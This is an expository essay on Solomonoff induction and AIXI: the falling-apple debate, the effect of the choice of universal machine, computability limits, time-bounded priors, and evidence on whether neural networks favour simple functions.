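Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *That Alien Message* that even a civilisation of humans much more intelligent than us would make poor use of its data compared with Solomonoff induction. In the essay's imagined civilisation, the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. Stars begin to brighten and dim one at a time, about once a second, and over a month and a half they transmit 4,194,304 bits. Scientists spend years on this message and, with the help of later ones, infer the physics of the five-dimensional world that sent it. According to the essay, a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, perhaps not as its leading theory but as "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". It might do so from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

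A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed this in April 2023, taking the passage to mean that three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable and that one frame each of an apple and a blade of grass would give general relativity a decently high probability. The passage could be read more weakly, as titotal acknowledges, but a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations without having deduced anything. The critique makes several arguments:

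- Successive frames are highly redundant. Once 20 frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the next adds little.
- The frames do not show masses attracting one another. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze.
- Simpler explanations are available. The ground might push or pull everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory needs an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in view.
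- The observations that favoured Einstein over Newton were far more precise. One was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

The regret bound helps separate the two readings of Yudkowsky's claim. On the weak reading, the claim is true, but the learner doesn't need to see the apple. If a program of k bits describes general relativity, M gives it a weight of about 2^(−k) before the first frame, and M also gives some weight to every other computable theory. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power therefore considers them all from the start.

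Singling out a theory takes data. The posterior weight of a theory with prior weight 2^(−k) is at most 2^(−k)/M(x), where x is the data, because no theory can give x a probability above 1. The posterior weight can therefore reach 1/2 only if −log₂ M(x), which is roughly the length of the data after ideal compression, is at least k − 1. A high-resolution picture taken with the lens cap on contributes almost nothing because it compresses to very little. Yudkowsky accepts the same limit. He grants that each bit can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability and that redundant bits do not count.

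By this measure alone, three frames could be enough. At 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, they contain about 22 million bits. Even after heavy compression, they would contain many more than the 9,999 bits needed to single out a 10,000-bit theory. The amount of data therefore does not refute the strong reading.

But satisfying the limit is necessary, not sufficient. If two theories give the observed frames the same probability, the frames leave the ratio of their weights unchanged, however many bits they contain. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame falls about 2.2 centimetres by the third. Relativistic corrections to this fall are about one part in a billion, or roughly a fifth of the width of an atom. No webcam could detect this, so the apple's motion provides essentially no evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory. It also provides essentially no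 evidence for either theory over a rule that everything in view accelerates downwards at a constant rate. If that rule is 500 bits shorter than general relativity, it starts with 2^500 times the weight and keeps that advantage.

However, one of titotal's arguments does not apply to Solomonoff's theory. The universal prior penalises hypotheses for the length of their descriptions, whatever the size of the objects they describe, and specifying a mass 25 orders of magnitude greater than an apple's takes very few bits. Newton's theory is at a disadvantage only if its whole program is longer than the rival's.

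A defender of the strong reading could answer that the learner has to explain the whole picture, not just the apple's path. A short theory of light, matter and gravity might account for the colours, the shadows and the shape of the grass more briefly than a collection of separate rules, and including general relativity might add little to its length. This is possible in principle, but such a program would also have to specify where in the universe the camera is. The two pictures in titotal's essay were made by graphics software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, and the mixture also includes competing programs of that kind. Nobody knows the lengths of the shortest programs involved, so the question cannot be settled by calculation. Until someone has at least an estimate, the strong reading rests on a guess about the prior rather than on evidence from the three frames.

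For a learner with limited computing power, finding a hypothesis to consider is itself difficult. Yudkowsky's best evidence concerns this problem. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry that general relativity uses decades before Einstein needed it, without any physical data that required it. This makes it plausible that a very capable reasoner would write down Einstein's equations early, among many other candidates. To choose among them, it would still need observations for which the candidates make different predictions.

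## The choice of programming language and the cost of approximation

The dispute over the falling apple depended on program lengths, which vary with the programming language. Solomonoff's universal prior is a family of priors, one for each universal machine, and no program can compute any of them exactly. Defenders of the theory reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate, and that a computer can approximate these priors.

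### What a different machine can change

Let U and V be universal machines. The *invariance theorem* states that there is a constant c such that K(x) on U is at most K(x) on V plus c, for every string x. This holds because an interpreter for V, written for U, followed by the shortest program for x on V, is a program for x on U. The constant c is the length of the interpreter. Swapping the machines gives the reverse inequality, usually with a different constant.

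The same argument applies to the universal prior. Coin tosses produce the interpreter with probability 2^(−c), so U's prior gives every string at least 2^(−c) times the probability that V's prior gives it. The total log loss of U's prior therefore exceeds that of V's prior by at most c bits on any sequence, however long.

The theorem guarantees very little on short sequences. Suppose V reads the first ten bits of its input. If they are all 0, V runs the rest of the input on U. Otherwise it prints twenty 1s followed by 0s forever. V is universal because it can run any program for U after reading ten 0s. But after twenty 1s, V's prior gives a probability of at least 1023/1024 that the next symbol is 0, while the prior of a more ordinary machine would strongly favour another 1. If the next symbol is a 1, only inputs that begin with ten 0s are still consistent with the sequence, so V's predictions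 match U's from then on, and V's total log loss is exactly ten bits more than U's.

A longer interpreter leaves room for more mistakes. Suppose another machine prints n ones and then endless zeros whenever its input begins with n zeros and a 1, for every n from 0 to 999. If the input begins with 1,000 zeros, the machine runs the rest on U. On a long run of ones, its prior gives the wrong digit a probability of at least 1/2 at each of the first 1,000 steps. After those steps, the constant is as large as the number of digits observed so far, so the theorem rules nothing out. Real interpreters can be much longer, since a 125-kilobyte file holds a million bits.

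Sterkenburg attributes the weakness to the order in which we choose the machines and the sequence. For any two fixed machines, the complexity per digit becomes the same on both as the sequence gets longer. But if the sequence is fixed first, we can choose two machines on which its complexities differ by as much as we like. Some pairs of universal priors even make predictions that never converge to each other on certain sequences.

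Appealing to simplicity does not single out a machine either. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can describe any prior as a preference for short descriptions by designing a code to match it, for instance by giving a three-bit code to anything with probability 1/8.

### A machine that keeps an agent on a bad policy

A badly chosen machine does limited damage to a predictor, because each wrong prediction lowers the weight of the hypotheses that made it. An agent lacks this protection because it observes only the results of the actions it takes.

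*AIXI*, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that read the actions so far and produce the next observation and reward. AIXI weights them by a universal prior and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, discounting later rewards.

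*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any computable policy there is a universal prior, called the *dogmatic prior*, that keeps AIXI on that policy unless the policy's expected future reward is very low. For the policy of doing nothing, the construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture of environments, ξ. It adds an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever after any other action. The dogmatic prior gives ν a weight of 0.5 and ξ a weight of 0.005. It is still universal because it gives every environment some weight.

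1. While the agent does nothing, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes. The data therefore never favour one over the other, and ν keeps 0.5/0.505, or about 99 per cent, of the weight.
2. Any other action earns nothing under ν and an average reward of at most 1 under ξ. Its expected value is therefore at most 0.005/0.505, or about 0.0099.
3. Doing nothing has the same value under ν as under ξ. If that value is above 0.01, doing nothing is the only optimal action.

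AIXI's predictions may be excellent even when a dogmatic prior makes it act badly. Leike and Hutter point out that it learns the value of its own policy correctly but never tests its false belief that the alternatives lead to punishment. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted binary digit, such a prior can make AIXI get only one digit in three right, which is worse than random guessing. On a row of slot machines, it can keep AIXI on any machine that pays something. The problem affects Bayesian agents generally if their priors can be reweighted at will. It disappears when the agent cares only about the next reward, because later punishment can't deter it.

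A second construction makes every action equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions, flipping the action at each step where the corresponding bit is 1. Since those bits are coin tosses, the scrambled actions are random whatever the agent does, and its choices do not affect the expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third bad prior, which stops AIXItl, a variant of AIXI with limits on running time and program length, from taking any action.

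These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the first two unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. One proposal is to require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine. This moves the choice to the reference machine, and it may not exclude the dogmatic prior. In the example above, by Leike and Hutter's count, running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes about seven extra bits. The interpreter in the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the policy, and "do nothing" is a short policy. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by weighting each machine according to how easily the others simulate it, but the method needs a stable set of weights, and none exists.

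More exploration would remove the dependence on the machine in one sense. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration to AIXI, and its average performance converges to the optimum whichever machine is used. But it must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, because the optimum is then the best reward available inside the trap, even if that is very low.

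### How far the ideal is from computable

The universal prior's probabilities for strings are lower semicomputable, but its predictions, which are ratios of those probabilities, are not. Sterkenburg gives a short proof.

Suppose a program could approach from below the probability that M gives to a 1 next, after any sequence. We could then build a sequence as follows:

1. Consider the sequences 1, 11, 111 and so on, and raise the estimates for all of them in parallel. Stop when the estimated probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2 after some number of ones. This must happen, because M learns to predict endless ones.
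2. Write down that many ones, followed by a 0.
3. Repeat the search for continuations of the sequence so far by more ones, write down the ones it finds, add another 0, and continue in this way forever.

Each search ends, so the sequence is computable and M's predictions must converge on it. But every 0 that step 2 or 3 adds comes at a point where M gives more than half its probability to a 1. This contradiction rules out such a program. The argument depends on estimates that only rise, because an estimate above 1/2 then proves that the true value is above 1/2. With a limit-computable quantity, the estimate could fall later, so the search could not safely stop when an estimate passed 1/2.

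AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, first prove that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. If AIXI's policy were computable, one could also compute an environment that gives no reward while the agent follows that policy and a reward of 1 forever after it deviates. The prior gives this environment some positive weight w. As AIXI follows its policy without reward, the reward it expects from continuing falls towards zero, and eventually below w. The reward it expects from deviating remains at least w, because the environment's weight has not fallen. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

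Two further obstacles can put AIXI beyond even limit-computability. First, when two actions have exactly equal value, no finite calculation can confirm that they are equal, so the agent's preferred action may keep changing. Second, Hutter's original definition of value for an agent with an unlimited future assumes that the environment never stops producing observations, which is harder to check than whether a program halts. Leike and Hutter avoid both obstacles by changing the definition of value and accepting any action whose value is within a chosen margin of the best.

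| Quantity | Level of computability |
|---|---|
| M's probability for a string | Lower semicomputable |
| M's prediction of the next digit | Limit-computable, but not approachable from one side |
| M without the programs that fall silent | Not limit-computable on some machines |
| AIXI, original definition, unlimited future | Not computable on any machine, and not limit-computable on some |
| AIXI within a margin of the best, revised definition | Limit-computable |

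Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable to be useful in practical research. Sterkenburg doubts that even this is enough. To make a prediction, one must eventually stop improving the estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which it fails. If no program can decide when to stop, the prediction cannot be obtained at all.

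### Charging for time

Any usable version of the universal prior must therefore give up its guarantee against some computable rivals, and the natural ones to exclude are those that take too long to run. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and gives each n-bit program prefix a 2⁻ⁿ share of the computing time. It competes with every rival that is short and fast, but its slowdown grows exponentially with the rival's length. The slowdown is a factor of about a billion for a 30-bit rival and about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit one.

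The *speed prior*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. In a simplified form, it divides a program's usual weight of 2^(−length) by its running time, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit does. A 50-bit program that runs for 2²⁰ steps then has the same weight as a 60-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps. Long computations no longer need a cut-off, because their weights become negligible.

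A time-bounded predictor must still be slower than the sources it can learn. No polynomial-time predictor can learn every polynomial-time sequence, because Putnam's construction uses any such predictor to build a polynomial-time sequence that it fails to learn. If that sequence is added to the predictor's hypotheses, the same construction gives another that the expanded predictor fails to learn.

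In 2026 Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure called *epiplexity* for what a learner with limited time can extract from data. It is the length of the program that, among those that run within a given time limit, minimises the sum of its own length and its expected log loss on the data. That program's expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that remains unpredictable. A million bits from a good cipher with a 128-bit key have low Kolmogorov complexity, since the key and a short program produce them. But a fast learner that does not know the key can do no better than guess. The best fast program therefore gives each bit a probability of one half, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy close to a million bits. This matches the experience of a real learner better than Kolmogorov complexity does. Epiplexity still depends on the choice of language, which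 affects both the length of a program and its running time.

### Two answers that do not combine

The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023, as Sterkenburg reports, that defenders of Solomonoff's theory cannot use their answers to the two original problems together. The argument runs as follows:

1. Different universal machines give different predictions. Defenders answer that these differences disappear with enough data. Each universal prior gives every string at least a fixed share of the probability that any other gives it, and from this it follows that their predictions converge with probability 1.
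2. No universal prior is computable. Defenders answer that a computer can use an approximation.
3. Computable approximations need not give each other's strings any such fixed share. Two of them can disagree forever, even on data from a computable source.
4. So a defender who relies on convergence needs priors that nobody can compute, and one who relies on approximation loses the argument that the choice of machine does not matter.

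The argument depends on its third premise, which is easy to illustrate. Suppose that on one machine the only programs that finish within the time limit simulate a fair coin, while on another they include one that always outputs 1. On an endless run of ones, the first approximation gives the next 1 a probability of 1/2 at every step, while the probability given by the second rises close to 1. Raising the time limit as data arrive may help with this sequence. But if a program sets the limits, each approximation is still a single computable predictor, so it fails on some computable sequences.

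A defender could make a weaker claim. If two approximations both give positive weight to the same source, both will learn it, so their predictions will agree in the long run. Two time-bounded priors can therefore agree in the long run on all sources within a chosen time limit. This guarantee is useful, but it makes the time limit part of the learner's inductive bias, and the defender has to justify it like any other part. The guarantee also doesn't cover short sequences. Even for the exact priors, convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions, and Saarinen discusses a result by Lattimore and Hutter that every predictor fails to converge in some such cases.

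### Does the ideal give any guidance?

In March 2026, Sterkenburg concluded that Solomonoff's theory has little to offer people who design learning methods. Solomonoff called the universal prior a "gold standard", and on this view a computer with more time can come closer to it. Sterkenburg objects that every computable predictor already approximates some universal prior, because we can choose a machine on which that predictor is the only program to produce any output within the time limit. We therefore learn nothing about a method from the fact that it approximates the ideal.

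Designers would also need to know which of the infinitely many universal priors to approximate. The theory gives no reason to prefer one, because all of them eventually learn every computable source. Approximations lose this property, and the theory does not rank them by how well they do on limited data. It therefore supports only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg questions whether all the mathematics was needed for that. Any argument for a particular universal machine would be an argument for a particular inductive bias, so designers might as well examine their biases directly.

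Ebtekar and colleagues, writing in September 2026, accept that no machine is neutral and propose choosing one based on what the learner already knows. Their machine has an extra tape, q, which holds all the learner's background information, such as its own code, the files it can reach and a snapshot of the web. They call the machine together with this tape the learner's *information vantage point*. A program can be short because it points to something on the tape, just as the words "Text of Hamlet" specify the whole text for a reader who knows the play. If the learner has a better programming language available, an interpreter for it is on the tape, so a program can point to that interpreter instead of including it in full, as in the invariance theorem.

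How much added information helps depends on how easily a program can find it. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible 410-page book. Directions to a particular book there would be as complex as the book itself, so having the library on the tape wouldn't make Hamlet any easier for the learner to find.

Their main theorem compares the resulting universal predictor with any rival. Let R(x) be the probability that the rival gives to the data x, and let p be the rival's code. Let M(x; q) be the universal predictor's probability for x when it can read the tape q, and M(x; p, q) its probability when it can read p as well. The proof has three steps:

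1. By the definition of log loss, the universal predictor's regret is log₂(R(x)/M(x; q)).
2. A universal predictor that can read p can also run it. A fixed short program does this, so M(x; p) is at least R(x) times a constant.
3. Giving that predictor the second tape q reduces its probability for x by at most a constant factor, because a fixed short program can ignore q. So M(x; p, q) is also at least R(x) times a constant.

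Replacing R(x) in the first step gives

regret ≤ log₂(M(x; p, q)/M(x; q)) + a constant.

The logarithm is how many bits lower the universal predictor's loss would be if it could read the rival's code. It measures how much information that code contains about the data beyond what is already on the tape. A rival with next year's 1,000 coin tosses written into its code can have a loss about 1,000 bits lower than the universal predictor's. But a language model that the learner can download gives a rival little advantage, because a short program can fetch it.

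A second theorem limits anyone's ability to produce a better rival. If an r-bit program with access to the tape and to random numbers writes the rival's code, that code contains, on average, at most r bits of extra information about the data, up to a constant. The program could exceed this limit by luck, but the chance of exceeding it by 20 bits is at most about one in a million, times a constant factor. To apply this to human engineers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that physical processes, including people, are computable. An engineer who knows something that the tape lacks can still build a better predictor, and the remedy is to put that knowledge on the tape.

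The theorem guarantees only that no predictor in the learner's class would have done much better than the learner. The learner's predictions can still be inaccurate. If the data are fair coin tosses, the universal predictor loses about one bit per toss, as does every other predictor that has not seen the tosses in advance. The learner can also fail when the world changes in a way that its data do not indicate. This guarantee is weaker than universal reliability, but it does not assume that the data come from a computable source.

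The guarantee also depends on whether the learner has updated on its past experience or only has it on its tape. A learner that has predicted a long run of zeros becomes almost certain that the next digit is 0. If it starts afresh with the same zeros on its tape, its probability for a 1 stays above a fixed positive number, however long the run, because the zeros have not reduced the weight of a short program that prints 1. Restarting the learner before each episode gives a separate bound for each one, but the bounds add up, so a learner that continues throughout has a better guarantee on total loss.

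The theorem has two limits that matter for agents. First, it applies to log loss, which allows a learner to hedge. If the learner must name the next digit and only mistakes count, an opponent can choose a sequence that makes every guess wrong. On that sequence, either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time, although neither rule contains any information about it. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such a sequence unnatural because constructing it requires the uncomputable predictor. Second, the theorem compares losses on the data that actually arrive. An agent under the dogmatic prior can predict those data very well, so a good bound on its prediction loss does not show that its actions are good.

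The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Sterkenburg is right that a computable approximation does not inherit the guarantee, and Ebtekar and colleagues do not analyze the trade-off between computing time and data. Their recommendation to aim for the bound applies mainly when the learner has far more computing time than its rivals. But the vantage point does let a designer choose a machine by asking what information the learner lacks, which often has a practical answer, instead of looking for a neutral language.

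Their example is an image classifier that identifies water birds by the water in the background, and therefore fails on a water bird photographed on land. If the universal predictor would avoid this mistake given the same training data, a better general algorithm could avoid it too. If it would make the same mistake, the designers have to supply the missing information, such as photographs of water birds on land. Nobody can calculate what the universal predictor would do with a real set of photographs, so for now designers have to argue about which case applies.

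## Do neural networks favour short programs?

Ebtekar and colleagues recommend Solomonoff induction as an ideal, and they also see evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. If so, the universal prior might help explain why neural networks, which are flexible enough to fit random labels, still do well on new cases. That explanation depends on three separate claims:

- Untrained networks are biased towards simple functions. With random weights, a network is far more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one.
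- Training preserves this bias.
- The bias resembles the universal prior, in which each extra bit of program length halves the weight.

### Functions computed by random weights

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed curve, called an activation function, to the total. Training starts from random weights, so one can ask how often random weights produce each possible function.

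Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured this for functions that take seven binary digits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 binary outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew 100 million sets of random weights for a network with ten layers of 40 units. They measured complexity with a formula based on the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads through a string, so a string that repeats 01 scores much lower than a typical series of coin tosses.

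A function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. Had all functions been equally likely, 100 million draws would almost certainly have produced no repeats.

How fast a function's probability falls with its complexity matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function's probability also halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of complexity 20 as one of complexity 100. If the bias is slightly weaker, so that each extra bit multiplies a function's probability by 2^(−0.9) instead of 2⁻¹, the functions of complexity 100 are together 2⁸ = 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over complexities for a network with typical random weights, so the two effects came close to cancelling.

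### Why random weights favour simple functions

Many more settings of a large network's weights compute a simple function than a complex function. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. They assume that a small "teacher" network produces the correct labels, and that a larger "student" network has random weights, each drawn uniformly from a fixed set of values that includes zero. The student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's units and the weights leading out of all its other units are zero. The weights leading into those other units can then have any values, because those units don't affect the output.

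For example, a student with 100 inputs, 1,000 units in a single hidden layer and one output has 101,000 weights. If each weight has 16 possible values, or four bits, any particular setting of all the weights has probability 2^(−404,000). But the student can copy a teacher with five hidden units if only 1,500 weights have particular values: the 500 that lead into the five units that copy the teacher's and the 1,000 that lead out of the hidden layer. The student therefore computes the teacher's function with probability at least 2^(−6,000).

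Buzaglo and colleagues then consider a learner that draws random weights until the network fits every training example. If a random draw gives the teacher's function with probability p, the learner needs at most about 1/p draws on average. In effect, it chooses from a list of about 1/p hypotheses drawn before it saw the data, so a bound much like the one for finite classes applies. In the example, about 417,000 training examples are enough for an error of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. If every setting of the student's weights counted as a separate hypothesis, the figure would be about 28 million.

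Nobody could carry out 2^6,000 draws, so this learner is only a simplified model of training. The theorem also assumes that a small teacher exists. It explains why random weights favour some functions, but not why those functions tend to solve real problems. A function is "simple" here if it needs few weights, which is not the same as having a short program.

### What training does to the bias

Developers usually train networks by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss on a few examples. Training this way could lead to functions that random weights almost never produce. To test this, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. As the no-free-lunch count implies, a learner picking at random among the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the training answers did no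 better than chance.

They also weakened the bias without changing the network's structure, by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. With a range eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the much greater number of complex functions. After training, the weakly biased network made significantly more errors on simple targets than the strongly biased one. The gap shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on the most complex ones. When they sampled each network 10,000 times in a test with 100 training inputs, every function from the strongly biased network had a complexity below about 70, and every function from the weakly biased one was above that level.

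A further calculation suggests that large initial weights harm training mainly through their effect on the bias. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the probability that random weights produce a function at that level by the probability that the best functions at that level fit the training data. (A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs fits 64 random examples with a probability of about 0.1 per cent.) The calculation uses no information about gradient descent, yet it closely predicted the complexity of the trained functions for both networks. This is strong evidence that training preserves the bias on this small problem.

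The evidence for larger problems is less direct. Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs, and again a wider range of initial weights led to more errors. But these problems were too big for the full calculation, and the complexity measure was different, based on how densely the boundaries between the network's answers are packed. They also distinguish why flexible networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others. They expect much of the recent progress in large models to come from biases that the training method adds.

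Training might itself add a preference for simplicity. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) argues that it favours functions with small *circuits*, meaning networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. The paper studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, and defines a measure R of their weights. Roughly, R is the sum of each weight's size multiplied by how strongly that weight affects the output. One can delete all but about R²/ε² of the connections while changing the output by no more than about ε, and what remains corresponds to a small circuit. Conversely, any function with small circuits (and some smoothness) has a residual network with a low R. Together, these results guarantee only that minimising R gives a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size, so a function that needs 1,000 gates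 might end up with a million.

No known method of finding the smallest circuit is much better than brute force. But Jacot proves that the problem becomes easier in one respect for functions that are hard to approximate, which are those for which halving the permitted error more than quadruples the number of gates needed. The average of two such functions is not much harder to compute than the functions themselves. This property, a form of *convexity*, often allows a method that improves its answer in small steps to reach the best one without getting stuck. Jacot leaves for future work a proof that gradient descent finds networks of low complexity, so this is so far only a possible mechanism for what training does.

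### Short programs, small circuits and compressors

Even a bias towards simplicity that survives training might have little to do with the universal prior. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison is useful or even meaningful, since every computable predictor approximates some universal prior. In Sterkenburg's view, Mingard and colleagues found that a network's prior resembles the one implied by a popular compression algorithm. Sterkenburg thinks this may be significant, but only as a starting point for asking which kinds of data such a bias suits. Mingard and colleagues are also cautious, writing in an earlier version of their paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), that the connection might be superficial or profound.

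Lempel–Ziv complexity is a poor substitute for Kolmogorov complexity because it detects repeated patterns but misses many other regularities. For example, a short program can generate the output of a good cipher, but the Lempel–Ziv complexity of that output is about as high as that of a series of coin tosses. Strings of 128 digits are also very short for estimating Kolmogorov complexity, since changing the universal machine can alter the value by more than 128 bits. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures, which makes it less likely that the finding depends on one algorithm, but any computable measure will miss some short programs.

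Circuit size also differs from program length. A loop of a few lines that runs for a billion steps is a short program, but a circuit for the same calculation may need billions of gates. Jacot accepts that preferring small circuits works badly when the right program runs for much longer than its length would suggest. This preference is therefore closer to the speed prior than to Solomonoff's.

Ciphers show that trained networks cannot match either prior in general. The universal predictor soon learns to predict a cipher's output, but if the cipher is secure, no network that people can feasibly train will do so. Penalising programs for running time does not remove the difference, because finding the key takes a lot of computation but running the cipher with a known key is fast.

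Ebtekar and colleagues could reply that their ideal favours programs that are short given everything the learner can already access, so a model trained on much of the web has far more to build on than a blank machine. The experiments on functions of seven binary digits do not test this version of the claim.

### A link through singular learning theory

*Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed, studies models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions, as they do in neural networks. Consider a Bayesian learner that starts with a prior over the weights and sees n independent observations from one source. Under certain conditions, its total log loss is approximately

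nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss of the best weights on those observations. The number λ is the *learning coefficient*, and the term λ log n is the price of not knowing the best weights in advance. If every weight has its own distinct effect, λ is half the number of weights, and redundant weights make it smaller. With a million observations, a λ of 500 costs about 10,000 bits, and a λ of 50 about 1,000. The learning coefficient therefore works as a count of the weights that matter.

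Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove that the loss of Solomonoff's predictor M is at most this amount plus a constant. Their proof constructs a program that imitates the Bayesian model:

1. The program uses coin tosses to choose weights from the prior, then uses more coin tosses to generate data from the model with those weights.
2. Specifying the weights exactly would take infinitely many tosses. The program therefore starts with a large region of possible weights and narrows it down as it produces more data. It does this fast enough that the rounding changes the log probability of the t-th observation by at most 1/t².
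3. These errors add up to at most π²/6, however much data there is. The program therefore gives any data a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of the one the Bayesian learner gives.
4. M is a mixture that includes this program, so M's loss exceeds the Bayesian learner's by at most a constant.

The hard part was making one program work for every amount of data n. With a different program for each n, the constant could grow with n and dominate the λ log n term.

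The theorem puts program length and the learning coefficient into a single formula, but it gives no evidence that neural networks behave like M. It only sets an upper limit on M's loss, and the actual loss may be much lower. The argument also works for any computable Bayesian model that meets the technical conditions, including one that favours complicated functions. The theorem also concerns exact Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent.

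### Networks trained on the outputs of random programs

Researchers have also tried to train networks to imitate the universal prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a very small programming language and ran them with limits on program length, running time and output. They then trained networks to predict the outputs one symbol at a time. On such data, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayesian mixture of all the programs, weighted by how often each is generated. If a network could represent this mixture and training found it, the network would predict as the universal prior does, within those limits. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

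Larger networks did better in the experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues. Large *transformers*, the networks behind current language models, also did well on other tasks after training on program outputs. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks on random sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, and the largest networks matched the best possible predictor. Networks can therefore learn to make the predictions of a Bayesian mixture, at least on the kind of data they were trained on. A prior can be universal without choosing programs by fair coin tosses, so the researchers could also sample some programs more often than others. This produced 137 times as many "interesting" programs in their programming language.

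Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, let a second network choose the programs. Both networks are transformers that start from random weights. The generator writes programs for a universal machine, and the learner predicts the bytes those programs output. The generator's reward is higher when training on the output would move the learner's weights along the line they have been following recently. Rewarding it for output that is hard to predict would encourage it to produce random noise. Neither network trains on natural data, although Cowsik and colleagues used web text and DNA sequences to choose settings such as the learning rate.

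The learner's predictions of text, images, speech and melodies improved steadily as the computing budget grew. It also learned new tasks from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Given enough examples, it was almost always right when reversing a string, simulating a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first removed) or recalling which items were paired. When adding two numbers, it began to get the four lowest binary digits right after about four examples and the four highest after about eight.

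For comparison, Cowsik and colleagues trained networks on programs from a fixed distribution modelled on Solomonoff's, in which shorter programs are more likely. These networks improved much more slowly and showed little sign of learning from examples in their input. The researchers also searched 164 million programs from the fixed distribution for five kinds of mathematical sequence and found only arithmetic ones, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The generator also produced geometric, Fibonacci, quadratic and cubic sequences within its first 512 rounds. The researchers estimate that the fixed distribution would need more than 53,000 rounds to produce each kind.

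This result counts against the idea that a preference for short programs is enough in practice. The networks that succeeded had a learned preference for particular programs. In theory, such a preference changes the universal predictor's total loss by at most a constant, but with a limited computing budget it had a large effect on what the networks learned. Networks trained on a more specialised source of data, artificial grammars, beat the self-taught learner on text and code but did much worse on images, music and speech. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, so these results might differ for larger ones.

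In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to run randomly generated programs step by step. It could then run programs written by people, including ones that multiply binary numbers and solve logic puzzles. This transfer is impressive, but the network receives the program as part of its input, whereas a predictor must infer the program from its output, which is harder.

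### Small average errors and rare environments

A network that does almost as well as the universal prior on average can still fail badly in a particular environment. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, assume that a network's total log loss on data from randomly chosen environments averages at most η bits more than the universal mixture's. If environments then occur as often as they did in training, the network's average extra prediction error is at most of order η. But in a single environment of complexity K, the extra error can be of order η × 2^K.

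Suppose the mixture gives probability q to the opening stretch of some sequence. Suppose also that the network copies the mixture's predictions exactly, except that it guesses at random for the next N digits of that sequence. The guesses add at most qN bits to the network's average loss, because the opening occurs with probability only q. But in an environment that always produces that sequence, the network guesses at random N times. If q is one in a billion and η is 0.001 bits, N can be a million.

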